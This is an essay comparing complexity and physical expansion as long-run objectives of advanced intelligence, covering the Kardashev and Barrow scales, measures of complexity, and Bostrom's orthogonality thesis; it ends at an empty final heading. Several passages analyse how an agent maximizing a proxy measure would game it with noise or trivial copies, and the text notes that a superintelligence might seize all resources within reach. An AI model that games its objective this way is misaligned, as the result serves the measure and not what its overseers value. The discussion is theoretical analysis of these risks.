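# Complexity or physical expansion as the long-run objective of advanced intelligence

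## The two objectives and how they are measured

Some writers on the far future hold that a very capable intelligence will, or should, become more richly organized within a small region by making better use of the matter and energy it already has. Others hold that it will, or should, spread through space and gather ever more of both. Most of the arguments apply whether the intelligence is a later humanity, its machine descendants, or a species that arose around another star. The disagreement has practical importance for astronomers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), who have to guess how an old civilization would live before they can choose what to look for.

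Physical expansion means growth in the volume of space a civilization occupies and in the matter and energy it controls. A compact civilization stays within about one planetary system and grows by using its resources better. "Richer organization" is harder to define because complexity has several competing definitions, but it roughly means having many different parts whose workings depend on one another.

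### Forecasts, recommendations and two kinds of goal

Whether civilizations will expand and whether they should are questions that need separate arguments. Civilizations could all expand even if expansion is a disaster and they should have stayed small. Physics, history and astronomical observations all bear on a forecast, but a recommendation also needs a premise about what is worth having.

A goal can also be final, meaning that an agent wants it for its own sake, or instrumental, meaning that the agent wants it because it helps to reach another goal. The two can lead to different behavior when circumstances change. A civilization that expands only to get energy will stop once it finds a more easily obtained supply at home, while one that values territory for its own sake will continue. Combining this distinction with the previous one gives four kinds of claim.

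- A forecast about a final goal: the historian of science Steven J. Dick's "Intelligence Principle", which the astronomer Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, quotes. Dick takes the upkeep and improvement of knowledge and intelligence to be the main force behind cultural evolution, and expects intelligence to improve wherever it can. On the most natural reading, better intelligence is what cultures are ultimately after.
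- A forecast about an instrumental goal: the philosopher Vidal (2011), in *Black Holes*, gives two reasons why a civilization might come to harness its sun. It may need the energy, or it may want to stop the star from swelling into a red giant and destroying life on its planet. Control of the star is a means in both cases.
- A recommendation about a final goal: someone might hold that intricate organization is good in itself, as many people feel about a rainforest, and that a civilization ought to cultivate as much of it as it can.
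- A recommendation about an instrumental goal: someone might urge humanity to settle several planetary systems so that no single disaster could end it. Settlement is then a form of insurance, and a cheaper form would serve as well.

### The Kardashev scale

The usual yardstick for expansion comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev. In 1964 he wanted to know how much power an extraterrestrial civilization could put into a radio transmitter, and he sorted civilizations into three types by their energy consumption. Type I stood near the level of the Earth in his day, Type II commanded the output of its star, and Type III had energy on the scale of its galaxy. The gaps between the types are enormous, so the astronomer Carl Sagan later proposed spacing them evenly, a factor of ten billion apart, with decimals in between. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations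 from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, uses the form that is now common:

$$K = \frac{\log_{10} P - 6}{10}$$

Here $P$ is the power in watts. A tenfold increase in power raises $K$ by 0.1. The scale starts at Type 0, which is one million watts. *Starry Messages* (2010) gives the example of a town of 10,000 people who use 100 watts each.

| Type | Power on the formula | Kardashev's own figure | $K$ of Kardashev's figure |
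|---|---|---|---|
| I | $10^{16}$ W | $4 \times 10^{12}$ W (humanity in 1964) | 0.66 |
| II | $10^{26}$ W | $4 \times 10^{26}$ W (the Sun) | 2.06 |
| III | $10^{36}$ W | $4 \times 10^{37}$ W (a hundred billion Suns) | 3.16 |

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at more than 600 exajoules (an exajoule is $10^{18}$ joules), 1.7% more than the year before. Gurses uses 600.3 exajoules. Dividing that by the number of seconds in a year gives $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ watts, whose logarithm is 13.28, so $K$ is 0.73. Because the scale is logarithmic, reaching Type I would take more than 500 times as much power.

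Other published values mostly reflect different conventions. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, set the Sun's output at exactly 2, which puts humanity at about 0.67, and report published values from 0.55 to 0.76. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) gives a version of the formula in units of ten megawatts, which lowers every value by 0.1. The meaning of Type I has also changed. Many authors now define it as all the sunlight that falls on a planet, a definition that Gurses, following an earlier survey, traces back only to 1994. For the Earth, that is about $1.74 \times 10^{17}$ watts, or 1.12 on the formula above.

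The scale doesn't imply that any civilization will move up it. Kardashev assumed growth of one percent a year, which would bring humanity to Type II in about 3,200 years and to Type III in about 5,800. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026), a preprint that promotes a rival measure, objects that linear growth also fits the record of energy use very well. With linear growth, reaching Type II would take about 100,000 times the Hubble time (roughly the age of the universe). Neither extrapolation deserves much trust, because both go so far beyond the data.

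The scale is also an indirect measure of physical expansion. Vidal points out that Kardashev ranked civilizations by energy and that later readers reinterpreted the ranking as one of size. A Type II civilization can surround a single star, so it can be compact in the sense defined above. A civilization powered by the light of a Sun-like star needs other energy sources only above about $K = 2$. *Kardashev's Conundrum* notes that a civilization that wastes its power ranks the same as one that uses an equal amount for sophisticated computation.

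The scale has survived these complaints because it suits Kardashev's purpose. *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (Ćirković, 2016) describes it as a practical guide to what a search might detect, not one based on a deep theory of alien minds. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) concedes that the scale is crude but finds no obvious better replacement. Rival scales tend to reintroduce physical expansion. Ćirković discusses one, by the futurist Galántai, that ranks civilizations by how large a catastrophe they could survive, and observes that its higher levels also correspond to a wider spread through space.

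### The Barrow scale

In 1998, the cosmologist John D. Barrow proposed an inward counterpart that ranks civilizations by the smallest things they can manipulate. He used a minus sign to mark the inward direction. Vidal added the lengths in the table. The last column gives Barrow's view of humanity in the 1990s, as Gurses reports it.

| Level | What a civilization can manipulate | Length | Barrow on humanity |
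|---|---|---|---|
| I-minus | Objects of its own size: buildings, mines, solid materials | 1 m | Long since there |
| II-minus | Genes, and with them the development of living things | $10^{-7}$ m | There in several respects |
| III-minus | Molecules and their bonds, to make new materials | $10^{-9}$ m | Some abilities |
| IV-minus | Individual atoms | $10^{-11}$ m | Only just entered |
| V-minus | Atomic nuclei | $10^{-15}$ m | Struggling to maintain it |
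| VI-minus | Elementary particles (quarks and leptons) | $10^{-18}$ m | Not yet |
| Omega-minus | The structure of space and time | $10^{-35}$ m | |

Barrow looked inward because, he wrote, manipulating the large-scale world "requires huge energy resources", whereas work at smaller scales had taken fewer resources. Gurses distinguishes this observation about the technology people have built from the physical question of what resources an operation must use at each level. Vidal adds that small devices are easier to test and control, and that the finite speed of light does not hold up their development. He also thinks there is more to explore at smaller scales than at larger ones, which is true when counting powers of ten: there are 35 between a metre and the bottom of the scale, and about 27 between a metre and the size of the observable universe. But nearly half of the downward range lies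 below $10^{-18}$ metres, where no experiment has yet found anything to manipulate.

The Barrow scale has no formula, so placing a civilization on it takes judgement. Barrow judged that humanity had barely reached V-minus, based on fission power and nuclear explosions. Under Gurses's stricter test, a civilization reaches a level when it can put an object of that level into a state it has specified. Reactors fail this test because they transmute nuclei in bulk without controlling the state of any single nucleus. Humanity still reaches V-minus because laboratories can control single nuclear spins. It also reaches VI-minus, which Barrow judged it had not reached, because laboratories can control single electron spins.

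The scale measures richness of organization about as indirectly as Kardashev's measures territory, because it tracks how finely a civilization can control matter rather than what it builds. A laboratory that can push one atom across a surface has not yet made anything intricate with that ability, and a civilization could in principle control matter at very small sizes and still build only dull, repetitive things.

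### Bits, operations, entropy and free energy

Neither scale measures what a civilization accomplishes with its power or fine control. Arguments about those accomplishments rely on four terms from physics and computing.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The result of a coin toss holds one bit. The suit of a card drawn at random holds two, because two such questions are enough to identify it. In general, a choice among $W$ equally likely possibilities holds $\log_2 W$ bits.

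An operation is one elementary change of state in a computation, such as flipping a bit. If someone flicks a light switch once, an onlooker who sees the result can work out the switch's earlier position. If the instruction was to make sure the light is off, the onlooker can't, because both earlier positions lead to the same result. Such an operation is irreversible, which matters later for energy. Gurses counts irreversible operations, each of which takes one feature of matter that has two possible values and sets it to a chosen value, whatever its value was before. These units are small, so adding ten-digit numbers counts as at least 33 of them.

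Entropy measures how many arrangements of a thing's parts are consistent with what one knows about it, and it can also be measured in bits. A new pack of cards in factory order has one possible arrangement, so its entropy is zero. After a thorough shuffle, the cards could be in any of about $8 \times 10^{67}$ orders, so the entropy is about 226 bits. In physics, the arrangements are the possible positions and motions of atoms, and there are vastly more of them. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system practically never falls. Putting the pack back in order therefore raises the entropy of something else by at least as much as it lowers the pack's, usually by giving off heat.

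Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. A quarter-litre cup of coffee at 80 °C in a room at 20 °C gives up about 63 kilojoules of heat as it cools, but a perfect engine running between the coffee and the room could turn only about 6 kilojoules of that into work. Once the coffee is cold, all the energy is still in the room, but none of it can drive the engine. Similarly, a civilization in a steady state gives off as much energy in waste heat as it takes in from fuel or starlight, but it uses up free energy in the process.

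*Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) bases a bold forecast on this quantity. It argues that living and technological systems favour whichever paths use up free energy fastest, so the climb up the Kardashev scale is "not optional or cultural". The forecast involves no goal, final or instrumental. Even if the proposed law held, it would leave open whether the climb was worth making, since a forest fire also uses up free energy quickly.

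The four terms apply to both expanding and compact civilizations. In a review of the physics of very large computers, Anders Sandberg writes that the laws of physics constrain intelligent beings whatever their motives or culture. He cites the view that economy, art and emotion are forms of information processing, just as thinking is. A reader can accept the constraints without accepting this view, since even a civilization with no interest in computing has to store records, send messages and get rid of heat.

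### The Empire-State and the City-State

Ćirković's *Against the Empire* names the two pictures. In his "Empire-State" model, limits to growth are soft. A typical civilization spreads among the stars, uses the resources of a large volume of space and keeps adding to the number of its observers. It is a Type III civilization or on the way to becoming one. In his "City-State" model, the limits are hard, and the civilization imposes some of them on itself. It mainly seeks to optimize whatever it does, especially computation. Growing past a certain size makes this harder, because signals take longer to cross a larger system and pick up more noise. The civilization lives on the resources of its home planetary system. Ćirković argues that the City-State is the likelier outcome, but the names are also useful to people who disagree.

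He calls both models oversimplified and extreme, and expects realistic ones to be mixtures. His City-State may fetch material from neighbouring systems without settling them, and he expects it to watch the galaxy closely with swarms of tiny probes. If compactness is defined strictly, this is already a compromise between the two models. Vidal ranks civilizations on both scales, and the type that interests him most, KII-BΩ, uses the energy of a whole star and works at the bottom of the Barrow scale.

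One physical reason for such mixtures is that manipulating small things can take a lot of energy, as Vidal and colleagues point out with the example of particle accelerators. A civilization may therefore need to move up the Kardashev scale to move down the Barrow scale. Efficiency need not reduce consumption either, since human societies have become more efficient while using more energy. Vidal suspects that the outcome depends on energy supply. Where energy is scarce, he thinks, efficiency sets the limit on growth, and where it is plentiful, a civilization can increase both its efficiency and its consumption.

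## What complexity would have to mean to serve as an objective

The writer Kevin Kelly asks on his website, The Technium, whether a cucumber or a Boeing 747 is more complex, and answers that nobody knows. He adds that the physicist Seth Lloyd has counted 42 mathematical definitions of complexity, most of which work only in narrow fields.

Having several measures of complexity is often harmless in research, where people can pick whichever one suits the system they study, but it matters more for an objective. An agent that pursues a quantity will look for the easiest way to raise it, which may have little to do with the examples that made the quantity attractive. For each definition, it therefore helps to ask what a capable agent would build to maximize that quantity. It also helps to apply every definition to the same four cases: a crystal, in which one small pattern repeats; a random string,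 meaning a computer memory with each bit set by a coin toss; a living cell; and a million identical copies of that cell.

### Measures of description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A physical object also has a value once someone encodes a description of it as a string. A million ones in a row have a low value, because the program needs only the number and an instruction to print. A million coin tosses almost always have a value of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the sequence can output it. The choice of programming language hardly matters, because it changes the value by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages.

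An agent that maximized Kolmogorov complexity would fill its memory with noise. The complexity of an $n$-bit string can't be much above $n$, and $n$ coin tosses, which take almost no effort, almost always produce a string close to that limit. The agent would have to replace any library with random bits, since spelling, grammar and recurring names make text compressible.

Charles Bennett's logical depth replaces the length of the program with its running time. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) describes it as roughly the time that the shortest program takes to output the string. More exactly, it is the least time taken by any program whose length is within a few bits of the shortest. A row of ones is shallow, and so is a random string, whose shortest program just contains the string and prints it. A table of the best move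 in every chess position would probably be very deep, because the rules of chess fit on a few pages but working out the table from them would take an astronomically long time.

The final memory state of a pointless program is as deep as a chess table if the program runs for as long and has no shortcut. An agent that cared only about depth would therefore have no reason to prefer the table, even though the table might be worth having. Aaronson and colleagues also object that short, fast programs can behave in very complicated ways. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, soon produces patterns that many people would call complex, so running time misses part of what they mean by complexity.

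Effective complexity, which Lloyd proposed with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, splits the description of an object into its regularities and its random details and counts only the regularities. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, give a precise version. They imagine a scientist who has some data $x$ and wants a theory of how they arose. A theory is an ensemble $\mathbb{E}$, which assigns a probability to each possible string. $K(\mathbb{E})$ is the length of the shortest program that computes those probabilities, and the entropy $H(\mathbb{E})$ is the number of bits that the theory leaves to chance. A good theory makes $x$ a typical outcome, with a probability not much below $2^{-H(\mathbb{E})}$, and the sum of its two parts exceeds the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$ by no more than a small margin $\Delta$. The effective complexity of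 $x$ is the length of the shortest good theory:

$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \min \{\, K(\mathbb{E}) \;:\; x \text{ is typical of } \mathbb{E}, \;\; K(\mathbb{E}) + H(\mathbb{E}) \le K(x) + \Delta \,\}$$

For a million coin tosses, the theory "someone tossed a fair coin a million times" takes a few bits to state and leaves a million bits to chance, so the effective complexity is tiny. It is also tiny for a row of ones, which has a short theory that leaves nothing to chance. Ay and colleagues prove that some strings have an effective complexity close to their full length.

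The line between regularity and detail depends on the choice of theory. *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019) acknowledges that the measure depends on the "eye of the beholder" and reports that Gell-Mann and Lloyd therefore choose the theory with the smallest sum of the two parts and, if several tie, the one with the shortest program. According to *A Measure of Classicality* (2021), this rule makes the result less subjective.

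Effective complexity also makes nearly everything simple. Aaronson and colleagues show why this happens with sophistication, a closely related measure. If a short program with access to random numbers produces a string, "a typical output of this program" is itself a short, good theory of the string, so the string almost certainly scores low. If the universe has short laws and had a simple beginning, the same argument applies to a living cell, because the accidents of its evolution count as chance, and to whatever an agent in that universe might build. Gell-Mann and Lloyd saw the problem, and *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations* (2010) quotes their warning: "If we impose no other conditions, every entity would come out simple!" Their remedy is to further constrain which theories are allowed. Somebody then has to choose the constraints, and that choice determines which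 features of the object count as regularities.

Without constraints, an agent could hardly pursue the measure, because the only known way to produce highly sophisticated strings is an artificial mathematical construction. Ay and colleagues also show that computing a string from a short description must take an astronomically long time if the string's effective complexity is above a certain threshold.

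### The coffee automaton

Aaronson and colleagues wanted a measure of complexity they could calculate, so that they could study why complexity seems to rise and then fall while entropy only rises. The universe began as a smooth, hot plasma, which is easy to describe. In about $10^{100}$ years it should consist of thinly scattered particles, which are also easy to describe. Planets, stars and galaxies exist in the time between. A cup of coffee goes through a similar sequence in minutes as cream mixes into it.

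The model of the cup is a square grid. Each cell holds a particle of cream or a particle of coffee, and at the start the cream fills the top half. At every step the program picks two neighbouring cells with different contents and swaps the particles. In another version the cream particles do not interact. Each one moves one cell in a random direction at every step, and any number can share a cell.

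To estimate entropy, the researchers compressed the whole grid with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, and measured the size of the resulting file. To estimate complexity, they first blurred the grid by replacing each cell's value with the average of a small square around it. They then sorted the averages into three levels (mostly coffee, mixed, mostly cream) and compressed the result. They call entropy measured after smoothing "apparent complexity."

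In both versions entropy rose, while complexity rose and then fell. The blurred picture compresses to almost nothing at the start, when it consists of two bands, and at the end, when it is an even grey. Halfway through, tendrils of cream reach into the coffee, so a description of the blurred picture has to record where they lie. The unblurred grid never becomes simple again, because by the end the position of every particle is random.

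For particles that ignore one another, the rise in measured complexity was an artefact. Where cream shades smoothly into coffee, cells near the border between two levels flip back and forth by chance, and these flips made the compressed file larger. Using seven levels and resetting stray cells to the majority value in their row mostly removed the rise for these particles, but it remained for those that swap places. There is also a proof that the blurred picture has a short description when the particles move independently. The expected amount of cream in a cell then depends only on its row and the time, and a wide enough blur averages out the deviations, so the whole picture can be calculated from the size of the grid and the time. For particles that swap places, the evidence is only numerical. Gzip gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest description, so it can't show that the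 tendrils need a long one.

Complexity eventually falls because the cup is closed. A civilization that takes in free energy and gets rid of its waste heat could stay in the middle phase for as long as its supply lasts. But apparent complexity is easy to cheat as a goal. Blurring removes only noise finer than the averaging square, so an agent could cover the grid with random black and white blocks somewhat larger than the square. This coarser noise would survive the blur and compress badly. Aaronson and colleagues admit that their measure relies on human intuition about what looks complex. That does little harm in a cup where nobody is trying to raise the score.

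### Measures of energy and order

Lloyd and the physicist Heinz Pagels introduced thermodynamic depth in 1988 as a property of a system's history. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, equate it with negentropy, the greatest entropy a system could have minus the entropy it does have. On this definition, a flawless crystal near absolute zero has about as much depth as its atoms allow, and more than a living cell made from the same atoms. An intelligence that maximized depth would therefore freeze everything it owned into perfect order. Reilly and Lloyd instead use negentropy to determine how many blank bits a system can offer to a computation. Blank bits are useful for computing, but few people would want them for their own sake.

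Another proposal is to measure the complexity of a computation by the free energy it uses. As a goal, this measure would favour a wasteful computer over an efficient one that did the same calculations.

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson divides the flow of free energy through a system by the system's mass. The result is its energy rate density, usually in ergs per second per gram, where 10,000 units equal one watt per kilogram. Vidal (2008), in *The Future of Scientific Simulations*, gives Chaisson's values to the nearest power of ten:

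| System | Energy rate density (erg per second per gram) |
|---|---|
| Star | $1$ |
| Planet | $10^2$ |
| Plant | $10^3$ |
| Human body | $10^4$ |
| Human brain | $10^5$ |
| Human society | $5 \times 10^5$ |
| Microprocessor | $10^{10}$ |

The table's value for society is the world's energy supply, $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ watts, divided by the mass of eight billion people at 50 kilograms each. It is close to Chaisson's own figure, but it depends heavily on what counts as part of society. Adding one tonne of buildings and vehicles per person lowers it to about $2 \times 10^4$, not far above the value for a human body.

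Vidal describes energy rate density as a measure of dynamic rather than structural complexity, and the two can differ greatly. The filament of an old 60-watt light bulb weighs about 20 milligrams, so its energy rate density is about $3 \times 10^{10}$ erg/s/g, higher than that of a microprocessor and hundreds of thousands of times that of a brain. An agent that maximized this measure would discard every part of itself except the lightest one that could carry a great deal of power. Chaisson's ranking may still summarize cosmic history well, since nothing in that history was selected for having a high energy rate density.

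### Measures of function and construction

Functional information starts from what a thing does. Choose a function and a standard of performance, and let $F$ be the fraction of all possible arrangements of the parts that meet the standard. The functional information is then

$$I = -\log_2 F$$

The biologist Jack Szostak illustrated the idea with short RNA molecules that bind to a target. If one sequence in a trillion binds well enough, its functional information is about 40 bits. Two equally incompressible sequences can therefore have very different functional information if only one of them binds. The mineralogist Robert Hazen, the astrobiologist Michael Wong and colleagues have since used the concept to propose a law of nature. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), they hold that selection favours things with more functional information, and that complexity therefore increases about as inexorably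 as entropy.

Even if this forecast is right, functional information is undefined until someone names a function, and an agent free to choose the function could easily score high. For example, if a combination lock opens to exactly one string of a thousand bits, that string has a thousand bits of functional information for the function of opening the lock. This is the most a string of its length can have, even if the combination came from coin tosses. The agent could pursue its objective by mass-producing such locks.

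The assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from basic parts when anything already built can be used again. ABABABAB takes three steps (AB, ABAB, ABABABAB), while eight different letters in a row take seven. Reilly and Lloyd describe the index in chemistry as the smallest number of distinct reaction steps that lead to a compound. *Defining Pathway Assembly and Exploring its Applications* (2018) discusses the approach alongside Kolmogorov and effective complexity. If the index is used alone, a long random string scores very high, as it does on Kolmogorov's measure.

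Assembly theorists deal with this by counting copies. Chance can produce one intricate object, but it will hardly ever produce the same one many times. ASU News' *New 'assembly theory' unifies physics and biology to explain evolution, complexity* (2023) accordingly presents identical intricate items as the work of selection. The *Nature* paper that it reports on combines the index $a_i$ of each kind of object with its number of copies $n_i$, in a collection of $N_T$ objects:

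$$A = \sum_i e^{a_i} \, \frac{n_i - 1}{N_T}$$

An object with only one copy contributes nothing to $A$, which makes sense when looking for signs of life. But an agent with a fixed stock of material could maximize $A$ by making two copies of the largest patternless object that the material allows. The formula counts an object once it has two copies. Making a third would require making all of them smaller, which would reduce $A$ by far more than the extra copy would add, because the index is in an exponent.

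*The transcension hypothesis* (John Smart, 2012) argues that advanced civilizations retreat into ever smaller and denser domains. Smart defines complexity more roughly, as the number of unique combinations of structure and function in a system. This is close to ordinary usage, and it excludes both noise and repetition. But it needs a rule for how different two combinations must be to count as unique. Without one, a million keys cut for a million different locks would count as a million combinations.

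Ecologists face the same problem when they count species. One of their tools, the Weitzman diversity, accounts for how much the species differ, but Wiesner and Ladyman (2019) point out in *Measuring complexity* that it needs a mathematical measure of distance. Whoever chooses that measure has to judge which differences matter.

### The four cases compared

| Measure | Crystal | Random string | Living cell | A million identical copies of the cell |
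|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | Low | As high as possible | In between | About 20 bits more than one cell |
| Logical depth | Low | Low | Probably high, given its long evolution | Hardly more than one |
| Effective complexity | Low | Low | High only with suitable constraints | Hardly more than one |
| Apparent complexity | Low | Low | High | Hardly more than one |
| Thermodynamic depth (as negentropy) | High if cold and flawless | Zero if nobody has read it | Fairly high | At least a million times one |
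| Energy rate density | Zero | Zero | Roughly $10^3$ to $10^4$ | Same as one |
| Functional information | None without a function | None without a function | High for surviving and dividing | Depends on the function |
| Assembly index | Low | High | High | Same for each cell; copies count separately |
| Smart's count | Low | Low | High | Same as one |

Most people would rank the cell as more complex than both the crystal and the random string. Kolmogorov complexity, thermodynamic depth and the assembly index don't produce this ranking, but the other measures can, at least with a suitable choice of function or constraints. Matching this ranking is a weak test, though, because energy rate density passes it and still ranks a light-bulb filament above a brain.

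### Whether complexity adds up

The last column of the table matters for the choice between growing inward and spreading out. If a second region full of intricate things adds to total complexity, more space allows more complexity.

For Kolmogorov complexity, Ay and colleagues state the rule. Up to a constant,

$$K(x, y) = K(y) + K(x \mid y)$$

where the last term is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when the shortest program for $y$ is already available. If the two systems have nothing in common, the last term equals $K(x)$ and the values add in full. If $x$ is a copy of $y$, the term is close to zero. A million copies need only the instruction "repeat a million times", and writing down that number takes about 20 bits.

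Logical depth behaves in roughly the same way. Two unrelated long calculations take about as much work together as they do separately, while copying a result takes only the time needed to print it. On Smart's count, a different system adds any combinations it has that the first one lacks.

The functional information of two independent functions adds, because the fractions of arrangements that perform each one multiply. How much a copy adds depends on how the function is defined. If both of two cells must survive, the second adds as much as the first. If at least one must survive, about twice as large a fraction of arrangements qualifies, so the pair has about one bit less functional information than a single cell.

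A copy adds at least as much negentropy as the original has, and sometimes more. Two 100-bit memories filled with unknown coin tosses have no negentropy. If the second is known to be a copy of the first, the pair has 100 bits, because reading one reveals the other.

Two of the measures are averages, so the value for a whole is not the sum of the values for its parts. Adding a second brain to the first leaves the energy rate density unchanged, and adding a potted plant lowers it. The formula for $A$ divides by the number of objects, so two equally intricate kinds of object in equal numbers score no higher than one kind alone.

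Wiesner and Ladyman describe a measure of variety that ecologists use, the entropy power $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the species mix in bits. It gives the number of equally common species that would be as diverse as the actual mix. A wood with ten equally common tree species scores 10. If one species makes up 91% of the trees and nine others 1% each, the wood scores less than 2. A million identical cells score 1, though whether copies have moral worth is a separate question.

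On any measure of complexity that adds across different systems, a civilization that wants as much complexity as possible has an instrumental reason to expand, because its memory limits how much complexity it can hold and more matter can hold more memory. The two objectives then partly coincide, provided that the civilization fills each new place with something new. The coffee automaton also supports this. Its peak complexity grew in proportion to the side of the grid, while its peak entropy grew with the area. A cup with twice the side therefore has four times the area but only twice the peak complexity. Four separate cups of the original size use the same amount of material as the large cup and, if their tendrils form independently, have twice its complexity in total.

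Someone who favours a compact civilization can reply that complexity shouldn't be summed across separate societies. Richer organization depends on how parts work together, so it is a property of a single connected whole. Two intricate societies that hardly ever interact don't form one richer society, much as two good novels don't make one better novel. On this view, the objective should be the richness of the richest single system, or the average richness, and distant settlements add little to either. Mathematics doesn't determine whether to use the sum or one of these alternatives. An advocate of complexity as a final goal has to choose, and the choice largely determines whether the goal also favours expansion.

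### Whether any measure is good enough

A critic can object that no measure of complexity is both computable and close to what people value. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) tests effective complexity against a list of criteria and finds that it handles simple and random objects correctly. It fails because nobody can compute it in general, and because it gives low values to some highly organized objects whose organization lies mostly in a long computation. Wiesner and Ladyman say that the inventors of the classic measures, including effective complexity and logical depth, meant them as thought experiments, and that these measures are not practical tools. People can calculate other measures, such as energy rate density or the size of a compressed file, but filaments and coarse noise easily score high on those.

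The objection about computability is the weaker of the two. People pursue health without a formula for it, and an agent with an uncomputable goal could still work with estimates. But some estimates are poor, since compression gives only an upper bound on complexity, and estimating sophistication requires searching for the best theory and the best use of that theory at the same time.

The best reply to the other half is to stop looking for a single number. Wiesner and Ladyman treat complexity as a collection of features, including diversity, feedback, robustness, adaptive behaviour, modularity and memory, and argue that each needs its own measure. An advocate could require all of these together, which would rule out trivial ways of satisfying just one measure. Coin tosses are disordered but don't adapt, and a filament has plenty of energy flowing through it but no memory.

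That reply is good enough for a forecast, which needs only a measurable trend, whether or not anyone values it. It is also good enough for modest advice, such as not replacing a rainforest with a plantation. It is less convincing as an account of what to maximize. At some point more robustness will mean less diversity, and someone will have to decide how much of one to give up for the other. The list of features doesn't settle that trade-off, so the decision has to depend on what people care about. Someone who loves a rainforest for its intricacy would be unlikely to accept a warehouse of combination locks in exchange, however many bits it contained, which suggests that intricacy was only part of what they valued.

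## Whether intelligence as such has an objective

Advocates of complexity and advocates of expansion both sometimes call their objective the natural goal of intelligence. "Natural" can mean that most intelligent systems will pursue the goal, that evolution produced it, or that a system without it wouldn't count as intelligent. People also use the word as praise. An argument is invalid if it shows that a goal is natural in one of these senses and then concludes that it is natural in another.

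Ćirković accepts that the drive to fill every available niche played a large part in the settlement of the Earth, but he attributes it to natural selection and denies that it belongs to life or intelligence as such. Other mechanisms of change, such as the inheritance of acquired traits, might prompt different behaviour. If he is right, expansion is natural to organisms that compete to leave descendants, but their machine successors might have no such motive. Human curiosity presumably evolved too, so the same doubt applies to the idea that intelligence naturally seeks richer organization.

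### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, denies that intelligence brings any particular final goal with it. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. On a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, nearly every point is a possible agent, including a brilliant one that cares only about counting the grains of sand on an island. The argument has three premises:

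1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends.
2. A search for the best means can serve any end.
3. Getting better at such searches doesn't force an agent to change its ends.

The third premise is the most controversial. A critic might say that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is worth doing and be moved to do it. David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire would answer the critic. Bostrom adds that even if Hume is wrong, the agent's existing desires might override the new motive, great intelligence might not require beliefs about what is worth doing, or a very alien mind might have nothing that corresponds to beliefs and desires.

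Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in any richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except for pain that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Monday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner. If "intelligence" included a sense of what is worth wanting, the thesis might well be false. Bostrom uses the narrower meaning because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, whether or not they are wise.

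He qualifies the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal may have to be connected to an agent's decisions before it counts as the agent's own. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns only what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply that every combination of intelligence and goal would be easy to build. It also doesn't make behaviour unpredictable, because designers choose goals, copies of human minds may inherit human goals, and the same means, such as acquiring resources, are useful for many final goals.

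Bostrom lists values that people associate with wisdom but can't assume a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human one) would share. They include scientific curiosity and the renunciation of material acquisitiveness. Such a mind might therefore not value understanding or complexity for its own sake, and it might see nothing wrong in itself with taking everything within reach.

In *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2015) finds it strange to dwell on which goals very intelligent minds could have in principle, rather than which they are likely to have. He points out that thermodynamics also allows, in principle, someone's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken. He argues that real intelligent minds won't be random draws from the space of possible minds, because people will build and teach them and their surroundings will shape them further.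 He also thinks a system that preserved one fixed goal through every redesign would tend to lose to rivals that could freely build successors unlike themselves.

This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the thesis that bizarre goals are likely. But it doesn't show that intelligence has a goal of its own, because on Goertzel's account the goals come from upbringing and competition. The point about competition is also less decisive than it looks. An agent with a fixed goal could build a very different successor that still served that goal. Bostrom also describes cases where an agent has good reason to change even its final goals, for example to make its promises credible.

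### The Intelligence Principle

Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, proposes the Intelligence Principle, which holds that cultures are likely to improve their knowledge and intelligence wherever they can. He argues from selection. Knowledge gives individuals and societies an advantage, and greater intelligence helped *Homo sapiens* outcompete other hominids. He expects the same among cultures, so any society that can raise its intelligence will do so, "or fail to do so at its own peril". Artificial intelligence is the most powerful way to raise it. He concludes that a technological civilization more than about a thousand years old has almost certainly become postbiological, and estimates that only one civilization in a million is still biological.

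Dick admits that there is no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution, so he extrapolates present trends using very general evolutionary ideas. His argument from selection also depends on competition. A society that stops improving loses out only if a more intelligent competitor can reach it, and a united civilization with no neighbours might have none. Even under competition, more intelligence isn't always an advantage. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent that can easily get expert advice might also not need to become more intelligent.

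Even if Dick's principle is true, it doesn't favour either objective. Ćirković suggests it as a motive that could replace biological drives in his compact civilizations, while Dick imagines postbiological intelligence leaving planets behind and perhaps roaming the galaxy as self-reproducing probes. Both fit the principle because a civilization can learn by thinking harder at home or by exploring. Dick adds that what postbiological minds would do with their intelligence presumably remains "a value question no less than for humans".

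### Open-ended intelligence

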